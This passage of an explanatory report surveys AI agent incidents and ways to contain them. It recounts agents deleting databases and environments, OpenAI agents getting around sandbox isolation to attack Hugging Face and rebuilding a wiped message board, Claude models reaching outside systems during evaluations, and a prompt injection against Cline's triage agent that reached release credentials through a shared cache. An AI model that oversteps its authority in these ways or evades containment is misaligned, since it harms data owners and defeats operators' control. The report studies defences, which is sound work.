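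In all three cases, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data survived because the agent couldn't reach every copy. The makers of a Swedish television show, *The Challenge*, may not have recovered their data. An agent with access to their production server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. Both are press reports, not technical accounts from the company, so the cause is less certain than in the database cases.

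### The disputed AWS outage

Four people familiar with the December 2025 outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, The Decoder reported. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, rather than AI. It said the "extremely limited event" affected a cost-management service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

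Both accounts of the December outage could be right. A misconfigured role would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production, which means a second person reviews access before a developer's tools can reach the live system.

### The Cline compromise

Cline makes a coding agent that developers run on their own computers. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes in unusual detail how an agent with few permissions of its own can endanger a much more sensitive system. In December 2025, Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports and requests that people file on its public code repository. The agent could run commands, and anyone could attempt a prompt injection by filing a report or request.

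The agent could read the code and edit the reports, but it couldn't access the credentials for publishing Cline's software, which were held by a separate nightly release program. But the two programs shared a cache, a store of files that saves programs from repeating work. An attacker who controlled the agent could use the cache to reach the release program and its credentials. A review of the agent's permissions alone would have missed this route, because the agent and the release program never exchanged a message.

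A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI assistant, on users' computers without their consent. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program, but the attacker could have used the same token to release a dangerous one.

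The incident involved only one agent, and much of the failure came from two ordinary mistakes, an unanswered warning and a botched credential change. But a multi-agent system has many more connections like the shared cache.

### Incidents in laboratory evaluations

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Containment relied on agents in separate sandboxes staying isolated from one another, and they did not. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards had been inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI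 without safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, and a later Anthropic assessment describes the fourth. The evaluations were run on the false assumption that the test environments had no internet access. Each run involved a single Claude agent, and no agent tried to coordinate with others.

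TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists August reports that models from Meta and Moonshot AI also got outside the limits of their tests.

### How often agents act out of scope

The most quoted figure comes from an Enterprise Management Associates survey sponsored by Cequence. The survey found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organizations surveyed (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The 202 respondents were IT or security decision-makers at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, according to TechInformed. All of these organizations had begun to deploy agents or were considering it.

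According to TechInformed, the survey counted any action outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access", which covers two different problems. OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew a subscription nobody had asked it to renew, which would have been outside its intended scope. An agent that used someone else's token to open a payroll database would also have exceeded its authorized access. Tighter permissions would protect the payroll database but might not have stopped the renewal.

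The 65% also includes many cases without harm:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
| A near miss, caught before it did material harm | 36% |
| No known out-of-scope action | Just over a third |
| Unsure | 1% |

Measurable impact meant consequences such as data exposure, disrupted operations, financial loss or reputational damage, according to SecurityInfoWatch. The 29% is a better guide to harm than the 65%. It represents about 59 organizations, and a random sample as large as the survey's would have a margin of error of about six points. It is a share of organizations, not of actions.

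Some organizations that reported no out-of-scope actions may have missed them. Just over 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Only 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

An earlier survey had similar results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which commissioned that survey, sells security software for AI, and Cequence sells security products too. Both companies benefit from high numbers, so the agreement between their surveys is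 weaker evidence than it would be if their interests differed.

These percentages show that agents at large companies fairly often do things nobody intended. We can't tell from them whether delegation between agents is the reason, because none of them separates single agents from multi-agent systems.

### Catalogues of incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 publicly reported incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 (about 21% of that year's total) to 77 in the first ten months of 2026 (about 57%), while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59.

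Growing use of agents probably explains much of the increase. People may also have become quicker to report an agent's mistake after earlier cases made the news. Without a count of the agents running, the catalogue can't show whether each agent became more or less likely to fail.

The researchers attributed 27 incidents to agents that went beyond their task, and 25 to agents that acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, file or recipient. One researcher checked the assigned cause in 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed every time. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

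Of the 72 incidents that occurred in the wild, 32 involved lost data, 10 involved disclosed data and 10 were containment breaches. In one case, an OpenClaw assistant had been told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost that instruction when it shortened its history to fit the context limit, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

Eight of the 199 incidents were in multi-agent settings. Multi-agent systems may make up only a small share of the agents in use, so the low count doesn't show that they are safer. It could also be an undercount, because when several agents contribute to a failure, the person who reports it may know only about the one that took the last step.

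The total depends heavily on what a catalogue includes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, about twice the 90 in the other catalogue. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates events in which someone suffered harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It classes the Replit deletion as harm, but a June 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration, because researchers carried it out and no customer is known to have lost data. A catalogue that combines both kinds of event in one total can't measure how much harm agents have done.

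### Incidents that never become public

Many company incidents probably never reach any catalogue. The PocketOS deletion became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it on social media, and the AWS outage because employees talked to a newspaper. A bank or an insurer would have good reasons to keep a similar failure quiet. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent small software companies and coding agents.

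A victim may not know about an intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 evaluation runs. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Few companies that only use agents could search their own records on that scale.

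Slow, undramatic errors are even less likely to appear in the incident record. If the enterprise assistant's outdated forecast led the company to order too few hinges, the managers might blame the forecast without learning that an agent had left out a date. The evidence on parallel work and wrong outputs suggests that such failures are common in multi-agent systems, but the record contains almost nothing about them.

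Reporting by AI developers is also incomplete. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported roughly 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to share answers. OpenAI responded that AI developers don't yet have a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

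Independent investigations have limits too. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the compromise extended. The public depends mainly on the companies involved for information on those questions.

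### Are these ordinary access-control faults?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. The company cases largely support this view. PocketOS's agent found a token with access to everything in the account. An agent without access to a production database can't delete it, even if its judgement is bad. Cline let strangers send text to an agent that could run commands. The fixes were also conventional. Railway delayed deletions, Cline replaced its permanent publishing tokens, and Amazon added a reviewer.

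But an employee with the same access who was fixing a fault in a test environment probably wouldn't have taken an unfamiliar token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The token's broad access determined how much damage was possible, but the agent's decisions caused the outage.

Anthropic changed its view in the same direction. In July it considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It later re-ran the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still believes properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents.

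The access-control explanation fits the OpenAI case least well, because the agents got around controls that OpenAI had tested rather than using access that someone had left open.

### Do the laboratory incidents foreshadow company failures?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said many other models would soon have comparable abilities. TechTarget said the lesson for companies that connect agents to databases and financial software is that an agent can do harm while pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody expected.

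The test conditions were unusual, however. The evaluations asked the agents to break into computer systems, and the developers had left out safeguards that protect their commercial products. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have had no solution. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's software and instructions, its models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible.

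In its advice on the first disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two laboratories' reports in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That assessment still seems about right for companies, even though more laboratory reports have followed. No publicly reported case at a company resembles the Hugging Face incident in the number of agents or in how they worked together.

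Two of OpenAI's findings may still apply to companies. Its agents seldom gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took increasingly risky steps instead. Companies create impossible tasks by accident whenever a credential expires or a file goes missing, and the PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. OpenAI also found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Subagents in a company are supposed to accept work from other agents, so one bad assignment could spread without any hacking.

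The access-control remedy for PocketOS would have been a token that worked only in the test environment. The laboratory findings also suggest keeping production tokens out of any file the agent can read and giving the agent an acceptable way to stop and report that it is stuck.

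## How can a fault be stopped once it has spread?

Stopping the agent that made a mistake often comes too late, because other agents have already read its output. Operators can prevent further harm by stopping every agent, but this also discards healthy work. The research system Airlock avoids much of this trade-off by recording which agent read what. In its main tests, with about seven agents, it blocked every harmful action after the alert and usually kept most of the healthy work, but it relies on the alert being accurate. Commercial platforms can stop an agent or a session, but largely leave the operator to work out where else the fault has spread.

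### What the usual controls miss

Suppose someone at the folding-chair company discovers that the sales totals stop in May. By then the code specialist has read them, the background job is forecasting region by region, and a purchasing agent is about to order hinges based on the forecast.

The company could reject the totals so that no other agent can read them, but that doesn't help the agents that have already read them. Cancelling the data specialist's task would have no effect, because it finished some time ago. Halting the whole workflow would stop the forecast, but also supplier reviews that never used the totals. Blocking all outgoing orders would also hold up routine orders for screws. Or the company could roll everything back to a point before the database query and pay for all the later work again.

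Zhan and colleagues reviewed the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols, including A2A, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Except for those that stop everything, each control acts on a single call, message, task, run or link between agents. None identifies which agents used a bad output. Cancellation is also usually only a request. Under A2A, for example, an agent attempts to cancel its task, "but success is not guaranteed".

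### How Airlock traces a fault

In Airlock, agents can't exchange data or act on the outside world directly. A program on each computer delivers their messages, carries out their actions and logs both. It also enforces the narrowing rule on delegated authority. A central coordinator combines the logs into a provenance record, which links each output to the tasks that used it.

When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator marks it as tainted and follows the links forward. If X₀ is the set of original faults, an item v in the record is tainted when

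v ∈ X₀, or v used some tainted u at or after the time u became tainted.

Under the timing condition, Airlock does not mark a task as tainted if the task received something from the code specialist before the specialist read the bad totals. Otherwise, as a precaution, it treats an agent as having used everything it received unless the agent declares otherwise, and it carries taint from one turn of a conversation to the next.

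Airlock then offers two responses. Full quarantine pauses every tainted task and holds its outputs and pending actions. A minimum cut can leave tainted agents running. It blocks them from reaching the actions the company wants to protect, such as placing an order, by closing the set of routes that causes the least disruption.

### A minimum cut with four agents

Here the code specialist and a report agent have both read the stale totals. Each is about to send its work to the purchasing agent, which will order hinges based on whatever it receives.

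```
                      +--> code specialist --+
data specialist ------+                      +--> purchasing agent --> hinge order
(stale totals)        +--> report agent -----+
```

The forecast and the report will reach the purchasing agent in four seconds, and the order will go out in six. The company has four switches, each rated by how much work unaffected by the fault it would interrupt, in arbitrary units.

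| Switch | Cost | Takes effect after | Must take effect within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the code specialist's messages | 2 | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Hold the report agent's messages | 3 | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Pause the purchasing agent | 6 | 0.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Revoke permission to order hinges | 1 | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |

Revoking the permission has the lowest cost but would take effect two seconds too late. Holding only the code specialist's messages leaves the route through the report agent open. The best choice is to hold both agents' messages, which has a total cost of 5, less than pausing the purchasing agent.

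In general, Airlock picks the set of switches with the lowest total cost that leaves no open route from tainted work to a protected action. It counts switch a as closing route e only if

now + β + L(a) < d(e)

where L(a) is the time the switch needs to take effect, d(e) is the earliest moment the route could lead to an action, and β is a planning allowance of 50 milliseconds. This problem is very hard to solve in general. It becomes easy when the switches on each agent are nested, as when pausing an agent also blocks everything that holding its messages would block. Airlock's solver then needs about 0.03 milliseconds.

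Because agents keep working while the commands travel, Airlock may first place more holds than seem necessary. It waits until each computer involved has confirmed the holds and sent its log up to that point, then recalculates the cut and releases the holds that aren't needed. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected target after this confirmation, provided that the alert named the true sources and every action passes through the system. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests, and harmful actions can still go out before it arrives.

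### The smart-home experiment

When the late alert came in the smart-home service described earlier, seven bad lamp commands had already gone out. Another 13 could still be prevented, the first of which was due 7.6 seconds later. Zhan and colleagues tried several controls on this service, running each five times. The table shows the average results for each control after the late alert.

| Control | Bad lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Commands from the unrelated automation agent |
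|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule made no difference because the assistant already had it in memory. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent. Both versions of Airlock stopped the 13 bad commands and kept the automation running.

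But stopping the planner's team, which included the assistant, worked as well as full quarantine. With the minimum cut, the assistant kept answering, but none of its answers were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the simplest controls, but weaker evidence that a company needs something as elaborate as Airlock.

The simplest control, rejecting the schedule, outperformed Airlock when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. It kept all 45 answers correct, while each version of Airlock averaged nine correct answers because it blocked the read in time in only one run out of five. In simulations, the minimum cut blocked the read every time once the experimenters stopped counting wrong answers as useful work.

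### How Airlock compares with existing frameworks

Zhan and colleagues also ran the same workflows and faults through A2A, LangGraph and Airlock. In the table, "healthy work" means tasks that had not used bad data but were at risk from the fault or the response to it.

| Control | Runs with no harmful action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
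| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint eventually recovered nearly all the healthy work, but it meant rerunning 111 tasks and repeating 25 external actions. Some repeats are harmless, such as sending a lamp the same command twice, but a repeated order might cause a supplier to ship twice.

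In a second comparison, of 54 runs on Airlock's own software, stopping a team prevented all harm in only 15 runs, because faults often crossed into other teams. Blocking every protected type of action prevented all harm in all 54 runs but kept a median of 65% of the healthy work.

When faults spread at an ordinary pace, Airlock's minimum cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work than its full quarantine, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.185), and needed about twice as many control messages. The minimum cut was clearly better only when faulty agents kept creating tasks and taking undeclared actions. In that case, it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%.

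A simpler version that held tainted outputs and actions, without pausing any agent, also contained the fault in all 54 runs and kept a median of 94% of the work. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which agent read what. Companies should find a basic provenance record much easier to build than a system that calculates minimum cuts.

The agents in these comparisons were scripted programs. For a more realistic test, the experimenters had language models prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar with one corrupted booking. The models that read the booking accepted it in every run with the fault. After the alert, agents running on five models issued 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements without containment, and none with Airlock. When the corruption began with the main planner, full quarantine stopped the user assistant from answering, while the minimum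 cut let it correctly answer five of six questions, all except the one about the room with the bad booking.

### What Airlock depends on

Airlock takes the alert as given. In the comparisons above, the alert named the exact origin of the fault, which a company often won't know. The best attribution methods find the faulty step in only about a third to a half of failed runs, and they may take longer than a pending order allows.

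When an alert identified only a downstream symptom, Airlock ranked the possible origins by tracing the record backwards. In 36 test runs, it always ranked the true origin second, behind the symptom itself. Containment that started from the top-ranked candidate was clean in 27 runs. It failed in all nine runs where a corrupted plan had also spread to other branches. A cautious operator could start from every likely origin at once, but this would stop more healthy work.

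The system also has built-in detectors, which caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its authority or its time limit. They wouldn't catch stale sales totals, because the data specialist exceeded neither.

Airlock requires every protected action to pass through its gateway, but a coding agent that runs under an employee's login could go around it. Zhan and colleagues also exclude agents that adapt to evade the system. They cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to build better containment, but those agents got around controls, so Airlock's guarantees wouldn't necessarily have held against them.

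Workflow size is another constraint. In a stress test with 63 agents, log entries reached the coordinator up to about two minutes late, and harmful actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, but it couldn't stop actions that went ahead before their log entries arrived. DBS's chain of 70 to 80 agents would be well beyond what the prototype can handle. On smaller workflows, total running time with Airlock was within 8.5% of that with A2A.

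The provenance record shows what an agent was exposed to, which may be much more than what influenced it. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three messages based on an old version led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. Agents that read a bad document to repair it also became tainted. Unless someone can declare repaired work clean, the quarantine will keep growing.

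### Why stopped work may continue

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework. In all six, work could still take effect after the operator had cancelled it, depending on how the tool ran. For example, a program may report that it has stopped while a tool it started earlier finishes sending an email.

Approval gates had a similar gap. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for approval of the hinge order and, in the same step, emails the supplier to confirm it. The gate pauses the order, but the email goes out while the manager is still deciding. This happened in all five frameworks that offered approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate went ahead during the pause, and none of the later actions did.

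Khan then had four language models drive LangGraph on three tasks likely to cause the problem. An action that should have waited took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because models working on a customer-service benchmark usually took consequential actions one at a time. Public bug trackers contain 13 reports of related failures, six of them about work that ran again after a pause. Five concern parallel approvals, though none states that an action went ahead while someone was deciding.

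When Khan put a separate gate between the framework and the outside world, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The gate added about a millisecond per action. Like Airlock's gateway, it protects only against actions that pass through it.

Delegation makes it even harder to stop a fault completely. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and observes its process end. All three checks suggest the task has stopped, but it had already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a supplier. Another worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into an order. Deleting that worker might be the wrong remedy, because it may also be doing authorized work for somebody else.

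One proposed method is to retire the authority behind the original request. Each service that could carry out a protected action sets up a barrier against that authority and accounts for everything it accepted earlier. The controller then reports the authority as finished, still partly live, or unknown. If a service doesn't reply, its status counts as unknown, however long the controller waits. The method gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but the tests were scripted and involved no real suppliers' systems.

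Stopping the current agents may not keep a fault from returning. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped the shared software repository that its agents had been using as a message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. They still had the credentials that made the first one possible.

These technical delays are short compared with the time people take. More than half of the organizations in the Enterprise Management Associates survey needed hours and manual work to contain an out-of-scope action. Cutting the delay of a control signal from two seconds to a fifth of a second would help them little until they detect faults sooner and decide who may act.

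### What companies can buy

Foundry, Microsoft's agent platform, gives each hosted agent its own identity, runs each session in a separate sandbox and records traces by default, according to the company's guide to the enterprise assistant. A session usually covers one piece of work, such as one user's chat. According to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions*, the platform shuts down an idle session's computing after 15 minutes but can keep its files for up to 30 days. A file of stale totals could therefore be used again when the manager returns to the chat. Deleting the session ends the sandbox.

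The command in Microsoft's *Stop a session* terminates one named session. If the data specialist and the code specialist run in different sessions, stopping one leaves the other running. The operator has to work out from the traces which sessions used the totals, but default traces don't record that.

Administrators have broader controls, but the names of these controls can be misleading. According to Microsoft's guidance from May 2026, "Block" only hides an agent from users in Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the agent keeps working everywhere else. "Stop" shuts it down on every channel, for every team or customer that uses it, and "Delete" is permanent. At that time, "Stop" worked for published agent applications but not for individual agents still in a project. "Stop" also requires a role that a company's AI administrator may not have, so the company should assign that role before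 an emergency.

Some of the most relevant controls were still in preview in late October 2026, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production. One of them limits an agent's outgoing network connections. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes how a company can write the policy, observe an agent's connections in "Audit" mode and then block forbidden ones in "Enforced" mode. InfoQ (2026) reported that in the sandboxes Foundry's hosted agents use, a connection to an unlisted address fails at the network boundary, whatever the software inside allows. This would stop an agent from sending the confidential audit to a stranger, but not from sending a mistaken order to an approved supplier.

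The other preview feature checks tool calls and the data that tools return. Microsoft uses classification models to look for risks such as injected instructions and personal information, and the check can block what it finds. Outdated sales totals contain nothing of that kind and would probably pass.

This list is changing quickly. Brady (2026) announced in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* on 5 November that resilience for hosted agents had become generally available, meaning Microsoft supports it for production. Resilience makes a dependable stop command more important, because a job that can recover from a crash might also recover after an operator kills its process. A company should check the current status of the network and tool-call controls before relying on them.

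UiPath, which sells business automation software, takes a more predictable approach to tool calls. With its *Custom guardrails*, developers write fixed rules for each tool and specify when a person must step in. The folding-chair company could require a manager's approval for any hinge order above a certain amount, or for any forecast based on undated totals. Fixed rules are easier to test than a classification model, but somebody has to anticipate the fault.

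These controls act on an agent, a session, a network address or a tool call, so a company that wants to trace bad data from one agent to another will probably have to build its own way to do it. A simple version would give every output an ID and store the IDs of the inputs used to produce it. An operator could then find and hold every output based on the stale totals, much as Airlock's stripped-down version did.

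### Spending limits and the cost of delay

Spending limits can stop a runaway system even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. They work best when they cover a whole branch of delegated work, because separate limits on each subagent's spending or steps don't cap the total. Zhan and colleagues set time limits and quotas for each branch, and the system ends any task that exceeds them.

A limit still allows some overspending if it takes time to act. The most the agents can spend is

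B + n × r × d

where B is the budget, n is the number of agents, r is what each spends per minute, and d is the delay in minutes between reaching the budget and stopping. With a budget of $40 and 20 subagents that each spend $0.50 a minute, a ten-minute delay adds $100. The delay could be far longer at the 21% of companies in VentureBeat's survey that couldn't stop an agent's spending in real time.

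For unexpected costs, Microsoft advises administrators to notify the agent's owners first, and to consider stopping the agent only if the costs are critical and the owners don't respond. That makes sense for an agent that several teams share, but waiting for a reply delays the stop. An automatic limit agreed with the owners in advance avoids this delay.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Once a fault has stopped spreading, the company still has to repair what the fault changed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback. One restores an agent's memory, another compensates for a half-finished workflow, and the third reverses an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey found that rollback was the capability researchers had developed least, and that reversing outside effects was rarer still.

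Restoring memory takes more than deleting one wrong fact. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), three agents shared a memory that contained a revoked policy. The agent responsible for acting still took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs when it used the memory's default search. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that a rollback also cover summaries and other material derived from the bad entry. It advises companies to quarantine that material and record where it came from before deleting anything, because a hasty clean-up can destroy the evidence of how far the fault spread.

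A rollback cannot recall a delivered email or make a supplier cancel an order. Zhan and colleagues exclude completed actions from Airlock's guarantee, and Zhu and Wang exclude them from theirs. The best protection is to delay irreversible actions until the company has had a fair chance to find a fault. In the smart-home experiment, delaying every lamp command by more than 15 seconds would have held all seven early commands until after the alert, but few people would wait that long for a light to turn on.

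A hinge order can wait overnight. The purchasing agent could prepare it in the afternoon, and an ordinary program could check the date of the latest sales record before releasing it in the morning. If the check fails, the company can cancel the draft instead of negotiating a return. If an action is urgent and can't be undone, a person should approve it, and the approval gate should sit outside the agent framework so that no other action in the same step can get past it.

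## What do governments and standards bodies ask of companies that deploy agents?

The main official documents on AI agents are voluntary. They make largely the same recommendations: each agent should have its own identity, delegated authority should be narrow and recorded, a person should approve high-impact actions, and someone should be accountable for each agent. Companies' binding duties come mostly from general law, such as negligence and data protection law. The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that use AI in high-risk areas, but these start in December 2027 at the earliest.

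### The joint guidance from five countries

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four other countries, came out on 1 May 2026. It was the first cybersecurity guidance from the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies specifically on agentic AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five categories and make non-binding recommendations to organisations that develop, sell or run agents.

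| Risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker moves from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
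| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread through the links between agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which decision was at fault |

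The agencies recommend that agents start no unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain records who gave authority to whom. They also recommend that companies separate roles, so that an agent that reads data can't also change it. Companies should keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and log all exchanges between agents in one place.

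The agencies also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. But most of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey already retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

### Australia's report on interacting agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report examines failures that arise between agents. It isn't binding and doesn't commit the government to any policy.

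The report distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The enterprise assistant belongs in the first. But a company can leave that setting without noticing, for example when a customer sends their own agent to deal with the company's support agent.

One of the report's cases comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence.

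They also recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. If a travel request has no departure airport, the booking agent can see the empty field and ask, whereas an agent reading a paragraph might guess.

The joint guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together. The report by Reid and colleagues casts doubt on this. It cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that an action is right, even when they run on different models.

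The report recommends giving subagents narrower authority at each handoff and checking their authorization again before every privileged action. Shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down its subagents, and each subagent should have a time limit in case the shutdown fails.

### Singapore, NIST and OWASP

Singapore's main document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

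IMDA advises companies to give each agent a unique identity, list all agents centrally, and record whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user. It says users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the company should record each delegation. IMDA also warns of agents with conflicting goals, such as a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly and another agent that blocks refunds to protect revenue.

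The framework includes two companies' own accounts of how they do this. Dayos, a business automation company, sorts IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, mostly simple ones such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The drug company MSD restricts agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own system by default, because they may not have been fully tested across several systems.

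NIST offers less guidance on multi-agent systems so far. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is adapting NIST's standard catalogue of security controls to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The project proposes to cover five uses of AI, including multi-agent systems, but its page, updated on 20 October, lists a draft outline only for predictive AI.

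NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends restricting agents to intended communication channels and preparing ways to stop them quickly. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which is also voluntary.

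Companies can end up having to follow voluntary standards. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers interaction among multiple agents, could lead to guidance that shapes procurement requirements and regulators' expectations.

### Who answers for an agent's action?

An agent isn't a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. The deployer may rely on a model developer, a platform provider, a tool supplier and the company that built the application. One company can have several of these roles.

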